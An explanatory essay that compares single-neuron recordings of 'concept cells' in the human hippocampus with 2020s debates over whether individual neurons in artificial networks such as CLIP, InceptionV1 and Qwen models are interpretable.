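Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured invariance in a way that did not depend on one choice of threshold. For each responsive unit, they compared the responses to all pictures of the relevant person with the responses to all other pictures, and calculated the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the person draws a stronger response than a randomly chosen other picture, with ties counting half. The Aniston cell scored 1.00 and the Berry cell 0.99. A cell that fired for only one of the seven Aniston photographs,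 and responded to the other six as it did to non-Aniston pictures, would score about (1 + 6 × 0.5) / 7 = 0.57.

They then picked 99 random sets of pictures, each as large as the real set, and called a unit invariant only if its score for the real set was better than its scores for all 99 random sets. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Thirty-eight of the 51 responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods. Eight passed for two different people, or for a person and an object. Most responsive units did not pass, so the famous examples are among the more selective units in a mixed population.

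One multi-unit responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to pictures of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistakenly identified as the Sydney Opera House. Its activity matched what the patient took the building to be. Such evidence about error is scarce elsewhere, but this is a single case, and a group of cells that happened to respond to both buildings would have given the same result.

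### Names and pictures

In a 2005 study, only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both pictures of a person and that person's written name. A later study found units that also responded to the name when a synthetic voice spoke it. Some artificial networks that learn from images and captions also contain units that respond to both a person's face and their written name.

Six showings per picture are enough to detect a response but too few to compare responses, so Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, showed each item 30 times. The items for each person were three pictures, the written name and the spoken name. Of the 450 units they recorded in six patients, 35 responded to at least one person. Some responded to several people, which gave 47 unit-person pairs. The response generalised across pictures in 77% of these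 pairs, and across pictures and both forms of the name in 28%.

The responses to different pictures of a person were usually too similar to tell apart. Names were another matter, as the share of pairs with a significant difference shows:

| Pair of items for the same person | Different strength | Different timing |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| Picture and written name | 35% | 44% |
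| Picture and spoken name | 37% | 55% |

Rey and colleagues describe the code for pictures as nearly binary, since a cell either responds at about full strength or stays at baseline. But these spikes could often be used by a later stage of processing to distinguish seeing Jackie Chan's face from hearing his name, if only because the response to the name came later. "Invariant" here means that a cell responds to the same person in several forms, not that its responses are identical.

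### How many things does one cell respond to?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues never claimed to have found grandmother cells. Some of their units responded to more than one person, and they had tested each unit on a tiny part of what the patient knew. They also pointed out that if each cell responded to only one thing, it would be a remarkable coincidence to find, within half an hour, a picture that makes a cell respond.

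Stephen Waydo and colleagues turned the last point into a calculation in 2006. Suppose a person can recognise 10,000 things, and a cell fires for one of 100 pictures. If the pictures are a fair sample of those things, the natural estimate is that the cell responds to 1% of them, or about 100. A single response is weak evidence, since the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to about 545 things.

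The success rate of the whole search is more informative. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, showed the same 100 pictures to 25 patients and recorded 4,917 units. If all units were alike, the number that responded to at least one picture would depend on how many familiar things each unit responds to:

| Things each unit responds to, out of 10,000 | Chance that 100 pictures include at least one | Responding units expected among 4,917 |
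|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49 |
| 10 | 10% | 468 |
| 100 | 63% | 3,117 |

In fact 785 units responded, 16 times as many as would have if they were strict grandmother cells. This corresponds to about 17 things per unit, so the estimate of 100 is probably too high for a typical cell. Researchers notice a cell because it responded to something, and a cell that happened to respond looks less selective than it is. Rey and colleagues estimate that about 0.2% of neurons fire for a given familiar person, which would mean 20 things per cell.

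These figures are rough and may overstate how many things each cell responds to. Some of the 785 units mixed several cells, some responses may have been false alarms, and cells that almost never fire are easy to miss. Researchers who choose pictures that patients know well will also find more responses than a random sample of familiar things would produce. But for the strict grandmother cell hypothesis to hold, these errors would have to account for more than nine in ten of the responding units.

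Codes of this kind are easy to read. If each cell responds independently to 100 of 10,000 things, two cells that both fire for dogs have on average one other thing in common, and three cells have an average of 0.01. Researchers can therefore identify what a person is looking at from a handful of cells, but not from one.

### Bowers and the case for local codes

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that neuroscientists had rejected grandmother cells for the wrong reasons. On his account, a code is local if each unit stands for one thing and its activity has a meaning by itself. Psychologists had long used models with local codes in which many units can stand for the same word, and the unit for one word can become partly active for a similar one. A code in the brain could therefore be local even if a million cells stood for Jennifer Aniston and responded weakly to someone who looks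 like her.

David Plaut and James McClelland replied that distributed networks can also contain very selective units, so a selective cell doesn't show that the brain treats its activity as meaningful by itself. Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman repeated that a cell that responds to many things is not a local code for one of them. Barwich later objected in *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019) that biological possibility is too weak an argument for the existence of grandmother cells.

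Bowers is right that a local code can include duplicate cells, and even the surgeon in Lettvin's story had to remove thousands. Cells that respond strongly to two different things are harder to reconcile with a local code. *A theory of the brain* (2012), which defends local codes, draws on recordings of a cell that fired for the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and one that fired for a spider and a snake but not for other animals. A defender can say that the first cell stands for famous towers and the second for frightening animals. But with so few pictures, a researcher can nearly always find a label that fits the responses. Testing the label requires using it to predict responses to new pictures, and half an hour with a patient leaves little time for that.

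Other pairs have less to do with categories. The review *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a hippocampal cell that fires for pictures of an aeroplane and for Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. Another fires for Jennifer Aniston and for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not for the rest of the cast. Such links can form quickly. In a 2015 experiment, researchers paired a picture that a cell responded to with one that it did not, and some cells began to fire for both. Because a cell's responses can expand this quickly, a fixed label is unlikely to describe them for long.

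Some neuroscientists think that visual resemblance explains more of these responses than association does. Runnan Cao and colleagues reported in 2025 that many cells in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to faces with similar visual features, so a cell may fire for two people because they look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and required a response only two standard deviations above baseline. Normally distributed noise alone would exceed that threshold for about two pictures in a hundred. They also note that the cells for single people responded after 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual processing. These criticisms are reasonable, but a late response can still reflect visual similarity, and famous people who appear together in films often resemble each other. Neither side has yet separated the effects of resemblance and association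 in the same cells.

### The same cells in memory and reading

Concept cells also fire when there is no picture, which makes them better candidates for representing concepts than cells that only react to photographs. *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* (2024), which covers 1,809 neurons from 21 patients, replicates earlier findings that concept cells keep firing while a person holds an image in mind after it has disappeared. In another experiment, patients steered pictures on a screen by thinking about one of them. Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues, in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, found that a cell that responded to a noun in a text responded again when the patient read a pronoun referring to that noun. Because "she" can refer to any woman, the response must depend on who the patient thought the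 sentence was about.

Researchers disagree more about whether the response also depends on the situation. In rats and monkeys, hippocampal cells often change what they respond to when the surroundings or the task changes. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine patients who learned pairs of short stories about the same person or place. In one story, the patient visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and runs into Jackie Chan. The second story places Chan at another time and place. The patients heard and then retold the stories 10 to 15 times.

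Of 737 units, 33 responded to one person or place more than to the other while the patients learned the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories, and none of the 22 units that the researchers could also analyse during retelling did so. A decoder that used all recorded units correctly identified the person in 84% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, but identified the story in only 46%. During retelling, information about the person appeared in the activity about two and a half seconds before the patient said the name.

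This is good evidence that one cell can serve several memories of the same person, but weaker evidence that the hippocampus contains no cells for specific events. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues, in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (2023), had people imagine and later retrieve unique episodes, and found neurons that were active for a particular episode both times. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that each episode provided only one comparison, and that a person who recalls an episode also recalls its elements, so an ordinary concept cell would also fire both times. Excluding that explanation requires overlapping episodes, such as the two Jackie Chan stories.

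Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, had more data and studied a different kind of context. Their 16 patients saw a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", then compared two pictures. Each session used five questions and four pictures over 300 trials. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 distinguished the pictures and 200 distinguished the questions, where chance would yield about three. One neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question, and another fired for every picture if the trial had begun with "Older?". Only 50 neurons responded to a particular combination, such as a train after the question "Brighter image?".

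In both studies, most neurons that responded to a person or thing did so regardless of context. Bausch and colleagues found that 88% of their picture neurons responded the same way whatever the question was. They also found neurons that tracked the question, while Rey and colleagues found essentially none that tracked the story. This may be because the question changed what patients had to do with a picture, whereas the waterfalls were only a background to Jackie Chan. With 300 trials, Bausch and colleagues could also detect smaller effects.

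If separate neurons represent the item and the context, the brain needs a way to link them. Bausch and colleagues found possible evidence of such a link in pairs of neurons recorded at the same time. Once the task began, firing by picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which provides much of the hippocampus's input, predicted firing by question neurons in the hippocampus about 40 milliseconds later. The pattern was absent before the task and persisted afterwards. It was significant in only three of six sessions, from two of four patients, so it needs replication.

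Some neurons also encode different kinds of features in different tasks, according to *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recorded the same neurons during a picture-memory task and a navigation game. Some neurons that responded to particular pictures in the first task responded to where an item came in a sequence in the second. Someone who had seen only the first task would have called them concept cells. This change is a problem for any view that a cell has one permanent meaning.

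### Categories in the activity of many cells

Studies that select cells for their strong responses are bound to find selective cells. Reber and colleagues instead analysed every unit they recorded. They used 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories such as birds, furniture and musical instruments. Among hippocampal units that met a conventional response criterion, 57% responded to only one picture, which taken alone would suggest highly dedicated cells.

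The researchers then treated each picture as a vector, with one entry per unit for how far that unit's firing rose above or fell below its baseline. The distance between two pictures was 1 minus the correlation between their vectors. Pictures from the same category had more similar vectors than pictures from different categories. In the amygdala, a clustering program with no information about the categories reproduced them almost perfectly, though it placed one computer closer to the musical instruments. It also grouped fruit with prepared food, and birds and insects with other animals. Measures of physical similarity between the images did not produce such groups.

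One analysis used only the units that had no significant response to any picture. Even these units gave more similar patterns for pictures of the same category than for pictures of different categories. Small changes in many cells therefore carry information that a search for concept cells misses. A decoder that combined these cells' activity could identify a picture of a bird even if no single cell responded specifically to birds. However, the analysis pooled units from many patients, so it shows what such cells could convey together, not a pattern in any one brain.

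*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) also points towards a distributed code. In recordings of 721 neurons from 24 patients, many neurons in each group helped to distinguish five picture categories, but each only during brief intervals. Most concept-cell studies rely on firing rates averaged over a second, which leave out part of the code if later stages of processing use that timing. Romain Brette's criticism that experimenters ignore spike timing applies to these studies.

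### Word meaning

Speech lets researchers test many more concepts than pictures do, because a patient hears hundreds of different words in a few minutes. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who were awake during brain surgery. They used standard wires in most participants and much denser silicon probes in three, and did not select neurons for responsiveness. Each participant listened to sentences and heard, on average, 459 different words in total, which the researchers grouped into nine domains of meaning, such as food, animals and actions.

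Forty-eight neurons responded selectively to words from particular domains. In the recordings with standard wires, 16 of the 19 selective neurons favoured just one domain. The preferences were modest, averaging 0.32 on a scale from 0 (equal response to all domains) to 1 (response to one domain only). A decoder using all the selective neurons together identified a word's domain 31% of the time, against 11% by chance. This shows that the neurons carry information about meaning, though far too little to identify which word the person heard.

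The neurons' responses depended strongly on context. They differed more between "sun" and "son", which sound the same, than between "son" and "dad", which belong to the same domain. This is expected if the neurons respond to meaning, because only the sentence determines which word the sound stands for. When participants heard the same words in scrambled order, selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19 in the neurons tested with the standard wires. Decoding also worked better for words that the preceding sentence made predictable. If a neuron represented "food" regardless of context, its responses would not depend so much on the surrounding words.

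Studies of the hippocampus during listening give similar results, although the best-known concept cells are found there. In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while patients listened to stories. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, and the pattern of activity across neurons represented a word's meaning. Words that differed more in meaning tended to produce patterns that were further apart, when the researchers measured meaning with language models that give a word a different vector in each context. Yan and Hayden (2026) also describe hippocampal neurons that each respond to many unrelated words, much like polysemantic neurons in artificial networks.

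In bilingual patients, the same research group found that the relations between word meanings were similar in both languages. According to Baylor College of Medicine, where much of the team works, the brain preserves these relations without using identical neurons for each language. A strict concept cell for "dog" would respond to the word in either language, so here the pattern across cells seems to be more constant than the individual cells. In *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* (2026), Cai, Kfir and colleagues later recorded single neurons during conversation and found that both individual cells and groups of cells reflect grammar, meaning and context.

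The findings from pictures and speech can be reconciled, because the studies used different methods. Showing a hundred famous faces and counting only very strong responses will reveal a few cells with narrow preferences, while playing thousands of words and measuring every change in firing will reveal many cells with broad ones. Both patterns can occur in the same hippocampus, and Reber and colleagues found both in the same recordings. The evidence favours dedicated cells in the limited sense that a few strongly active neurons can identify a familiar person across many photographs and stories. For categories and word meanings, it favours a distributed code. No study has yet recorded one cell's responses to thousands of pictures and words, which would show directly whether its preferences remain narrow.

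### What the recordings leave open

All these participants had a brain disorder, and many were taking drugs for it. The recorded cells are a tiny fraction of the millions in the region, and doctors choose where to place the electrodes based on the patient's treatment. Researchers also favour cells that fire often enough to analyse. In their 2025 study, Rey and colleagues left out units that fired less than once every ten seconds, which could exclude some of the most selective cells.

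The choice of pictures introduces another bias. Neurons in this region respond more readily to things that matter to the person, so researchers choose celebrities, relatives and well-known places. Specific people and landmarks are unusual concepts because each has only one member. A cell that fires for seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston generalises across her poses and hairstyles, which is different from generalising across members of a category, such as a terrier and a greyhound.

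Almost all of this evidence is also correlational. Bausch and colleagues could decode the question and the pictures more accurately in trials where the patient answered correctly. This would be expected if the brain uses these signals, but alertness could improve both the decoding and the patient's answers. Electrical stimulation is a more direct but coarse test of whether the brain uses them.

Brain damage gives a hint about what concept cells do. In the 1950s surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides from a patient known as H.M., who afterwards could not form new memories of events. Yet he performed about as well as healthy people on tests of perception and general knowledge. People with semantic dementia show nearly the opposite pattern. They gradually lose their concepts while their memory for events remains relatively intact. Their damage centres on the anterior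 temporal lobe, where researchers have made very few single-neuron recordings. Concept cells are therefore best documented in a region that people can largely lose while keeping the concepts they already know. Arruda and Quian Quiroga suggest that the hippocampal cells act as pointers, linking a person or thing to the events in which it took part, while the cortex stores the details.

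## Studies of single neurons in artificial networks

Doctors decide where the electrodes in a patient's brain go, and each wire picks up only a few cells. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can record all its neurons at once, on as many inputs as they like, and switch any neuron off. Despite this access, many researchers concluded in the early 2020s that they could not understand most artificial neurons one at a time, and they turned to other ways of interpreting networks. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that this had been a mistake.

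### How to study an artificial neuron

The simplest way to study a neuron in an artificial network is to run many images or texts through the network and look at the inputs that activate the neuron most. Because this leaves out weaker activations, a neuron with several functions may appear to have only one. *Curve detectors*, a study of neurons in the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, therefore also examined images that activated the neurons weakly. These images contained edges and angles, which resemble parts of a curve, and the study concluded that any unrelated second function would have to be rare.

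Researchers can also construct an image that strongly activates a neuron. They start with random pixels, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat this many times. This helps separate the features a neuron responds to from those that merely appear alongside them. If the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron all show dogs on grass, the synthesised image may contain fur but no grass.

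Written descriptions make an interpretation easier to test. A person or a language model reads the inputs that activate a neuron and writes a description, such as "names of rivers". A second model receives only the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each word. Suppose the real activations for "The Danube floods" are 0, 9 and 1. Given "names of rivers", the second model might predict 0, 10 and 0, which correlates with the real activations at 0.99. Given "capitalised words", it might predict 10, 10 and 0, which correlates at only 0.41.

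A neuron can pass all these tests without affecting what the network does. Researchers measure its influence by changing its activation and observing the output. *What One Neuron Knows* describes an image network with separate neurons for snow, mountains, trees and houses. When researchers set the activations of these neurons to zero, the network could no longer recognise ski resorts.

The *Neuron Persona Library* applies the same idea to each of the 442,368 neurons in the language model Qwen3-8B. It pushed every neuron up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?". In about 4% of the replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, in one case as a smallpox virus. But each push added a vector between 0.5 and 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector. A push that large can drown out most of what the model was computing, so its effect may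 have little to do with the neuron's normal role.

### From the cat neuron to CLIP

In 2012 a team at Google led by Quoc Le trained a large network on 10 million images from YouTube videos. One of its neurons came to respond to cat faces, although none of the images were labelled. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. They could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing that unit's value.

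The closest parallel to a concept cell comes from CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. One of its neurons responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares such neurons to the Halle Berry cell in the human hippocampus. The researchers checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%.

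CLIP's response to words also caused errors that people would not make. Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and the network classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. A concept cell may fire for both a person and their written name, but people don't mistake the name for the person. One reason may be that the cell's responses to the two often differ in timing.

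### The turn away from neurons

InceptionV1 contained a neuron that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several apparently unrelated things. For a long time, the usual interpretation was that the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it" (AISafety.info, *What are polysemantic neurons*).

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. Under superposition, a neuron can respond to a nearly arbitrary mixture of features. Neurons also respond to mixtures when feature directions don't overlap but aren't aligned with the neurons. Under both explanations, researchers should read directions across many neurons. Much of the field tried to do this with sparse autoencoders, extra networks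 trained to split activations into more interpretable parts.

A neuron's interpretability score depends on the describer as well as on the neuron. A poor score can mean that the neuron has no concise description, or that the person or program looking for one missed it. Two studies from 2023 reported low scores, which seemed to confirm that individual neurons were not worth studying. OpenAI researchers used a language model to write and test descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by their most generous measure. At Anthropic, a rater used a 14-point rubric to score neurons in a small single-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

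### Was the famous case misread?

Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project and worked on the early studies of InceptionV1. He is now at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and others had misinterpreted their best-known examples. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

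If that reading is correct, the neuron should respond to other V shapes, such as a shirt collar, but not to a cat seen from behind. Such a neuron would have a coherent function rather than being an arbitrary mixture, but it might not represent any concept that researchers want to track. It would not be much use for telling whether the network has detected a cat.

Cammarata also reconsiders a circuit, or set of connected neurons, that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. In this circuit, information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he has never seen another circuit like it.

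Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, without altering the network's size or training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. The coarser categories resemble the merging of categories in the information bottleneck. If superposition caused the mixtures, the smaller networks should have combined more unrelated things instead. Whether a neuron is easy to interpret is still a judgement, and other researchers would have to make it independently before the percentages could count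 as strong evidence.

### Neurons with two poles

Cammarata's claims about language models require a closer look at how their neurons work. Each layer of a transformer has one part that moves information between text positions and another, called the MLP, that processes each position separately. The neurons are in the MLP. In many recent models each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second sum u, and combines them:

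a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is its fixed output vector. When g is 4, SiLU(g) is about 3.9, so the gate is open. If u is 2, the activation is about 7.9, and if u is −2, it is about −7.9. When g is −4, SiLU(g) is only about −0.07, so the neuron contributes very little whether u is 2 or −2.

Such a neuron can therefore have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each sign is called a pole. The positive pole adds w and the negative pole subtracts it. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for much larger models. Counting poles separately makes sense because the two signs have opposite effects, but it makes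 neurons look more specialized than counting whole neurons would. A neuron whose positive pole responds to rivers and whose negative pole responds to tax law would count as two poles with one job each.

The estimate also depends on how many weak activations an audit includes. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat", a connection the auditing tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata warns against relying on any single score, and reports that about 97% of the mixtures were not arbitrary in smaller samples limited to strong activations.

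He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing begins to respond to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the letters and the phrase were unrelated, but following the neuron through training shows that "diy" links them.

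This account of how such mixtures arise is plausible but hard to refute, because a chain of small associations can connect almost any two things. Labels such as "famous towers" for human cells had the same problem. A stricter test would be to predict which related response a neuron will develop next. The network's later layers receive a multiple of the same output vector whether the text contained "diy" or "do it yourself". If two of a neuron's responses have become different enough in meaning, something else in the network has to distinguish them.

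### Testing neurons by what they compute

A Goodfire paper published a month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP is divided into many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. One shared expert also processes every token.

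Tigges and colleagues first measured how many activations the model needs. At each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. The loss measures prediction error as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For example, a rise in loss from 2.0 to about 2.06 would lower the typical value of p from 13.5% to 12.8%.

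That change is small on average, but it could include large failures on a few predictions. The average loss would rise by the same amount if 99% of predictions did not change and the loss on the remaining 1% rose by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely. That 1% may matter most to someone who wants to know how a model behaves in rare and dangerous situations.

To find out what the strong activations do, the researchers then traced which earlier neurons caused each one and which later neurons it affected, and grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal influence. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and claim only that the number of modes is small enough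 to list.

Studying what causes a neuron to activate and what effects it has improves on collecting the inputs that activate it. Two texts can look unrelated to a reader even though the neuron does the same thing with both, and two similar texts can activate it for different reasons. Studying causes and effects can distinguish these cases, which a person comparing texts can only guess at.

AI agents have also experimented on neurons and written descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage when the alternatives were random texts. The descriptions also helped agents write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Such passages are the text equivalent of synthesised images, and they are a good sign that a description identifies something the neuron responds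 to rather than a coincidence in the examples.

The most demanding test took one neuron at a time and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. Suppose the network's loss is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 when the neuron is set to zero, and that a perfect prediction could bring it back down to 2.002. The recoverable damage is then 0.008. In the paper's tests, predicted activations recovered 73% of such damage, which in this example would bring the loss down to about 2.004. Unlike the correlation scores of 2023, this measure gives more weight to activations that affect the network's predictions.

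### Looking at what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026) approach the same question from the output side in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They give three reasons researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons: a neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, the representation of a concept seems to change between layers, and many neurons together seem to store each fact.

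Their main example is a neuron near the end of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. It is active in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a text about the author of the fourth Gospel, which is traditionally attributed to John. In both texts, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Its output is easy to understand even though its inputs seem unrelated, and an automated description of those inputs misses the link.

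Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool that translates internal vectors into words, to check how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that only 1% of neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron may still respond to many unrelated inputs. The researchers could also easily have overlooked a second concept that the J-lens cannot express in words.

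Experiments found that moving a neuron's output to another layer mostly preserved its meaning. Facts were distributed across neurons, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In neuroscience terms, this would be a distributed code whose units can be interpreted individually.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This suggests that no single neuron captures everything a model represents about harmfulness, because otherwise a classifier that combines many neurons should add little. But neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

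### How much do clean neurons explain?

Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised Cammarata's essay, and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests are no reason to reject the findings, but they make tests by people outside Goodfire more valuable.

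Several researchers were less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall outlook for interpretability. According to the Chinese-language news report *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性* (商傳媒, 2026), his reason is that approximating what each neuron does is different from understanding how the whole network works.

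*Media Monitor* also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. No agreed unit exists for counting inner workings, so this is more a judgement than a measurement. It can be compatible with Cammarata's 90% because the two figures concern different things. For example, one neuron might respond to questions, another to names of medicines and a third to large numbers. All three could have good descriptions, but whether the model recognises a question about an overdose would depend on how later layers combine their outputs. With hundreds of thousands of neurons, there are vastly more possible combinations than descriptions. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

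The number of neurons involved is also a problem for anyone who hopes to follow a model's reasoning by reading them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first of Goodfire's tests on 23 open models. For each model, the researchers found the smallest share of neurons it could keep at each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%. In every family of ordinary models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share. But they had so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

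| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. Part of the rise may come from the test itself. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase allows them a smaller absolute error, but this seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise. These counts cover everything a model needs to predict ordinary text. Explaining one particular behaviour could take far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce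 with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful to the model.

The same study questions whether Goodfire's choice of model made neurons look unusually sparse. The 7.8% figure excludes the shared expert, whose neurons Tigges and colleagues never removed. When inneratom-ai included it, about 18% of the model's active neurons were kept, or 12% if the researchers ranked all the neurons together and kept only as many as necessary.

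Expert neurons may also seem selective because of the tokens they receive. A neuron in an expert that mostly processes computer code has few chances to respond to poetry. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective. The researchers concluded that in these models "much of the cleanness comes from the router's sorting". They have not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the router's choice depends much less on what the token is.

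The 95% detection score has a different problem, because random text is an easy comparison. Even a description as vague as "American places" would distinguish a passage that activates the Colorado neuron from most random passages, which mention no American places. The test would be harder if the alternatives were about Utah or Denver's football team. Even an accurate judge can also be wrong about most of the passages it flags if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be correct.

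testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the broader objection that results depend on the texts that researchers choose. The post suggests asking whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is "more informative than just reading the prompt". A description of the Colorado neuron does not add much to a text that is obviously about Colorado. The post proposes harder cases, including gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and malicious prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. If descriptions written for ordinary text also predicted activations in those cases, they would be much more useful for finding problems that nobody had anticipated.

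There is also evidence that neurons are not always the best units to read. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with its principal components, the directions across neurons along which activations vary most. The principal components gave a more complete account of the network and were easier for people to interpret. Cammarata's argument that architecture makes the difference might explain this, since AlexNet is old, but testing that would require repeating the comparison on a modern network.

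The recent findings, especially the tests of outputs and of predicted activations, are hard to reconcile with the view that most neurons in language models respond to arbitrary mixtures. The claim that about 90% of poles have one main job is less certain, because it depends on judgements about what counts as one job. inneratom-ai plans to test this claim with a separate labelling study.

### Artificial neurons and concept cells

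Some artificial neurons resemble concept cells. Both can be active for only a small share of inputs, and both can respond to a thing's picture and its written name. Researchers in both fields have also found units that respond to two apparently unrelated things, and have disagreed about whether a hidden link between the things explains this. The responses arise differently, however. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, while a concept cell can begin to respond to a new person after a few encounters.

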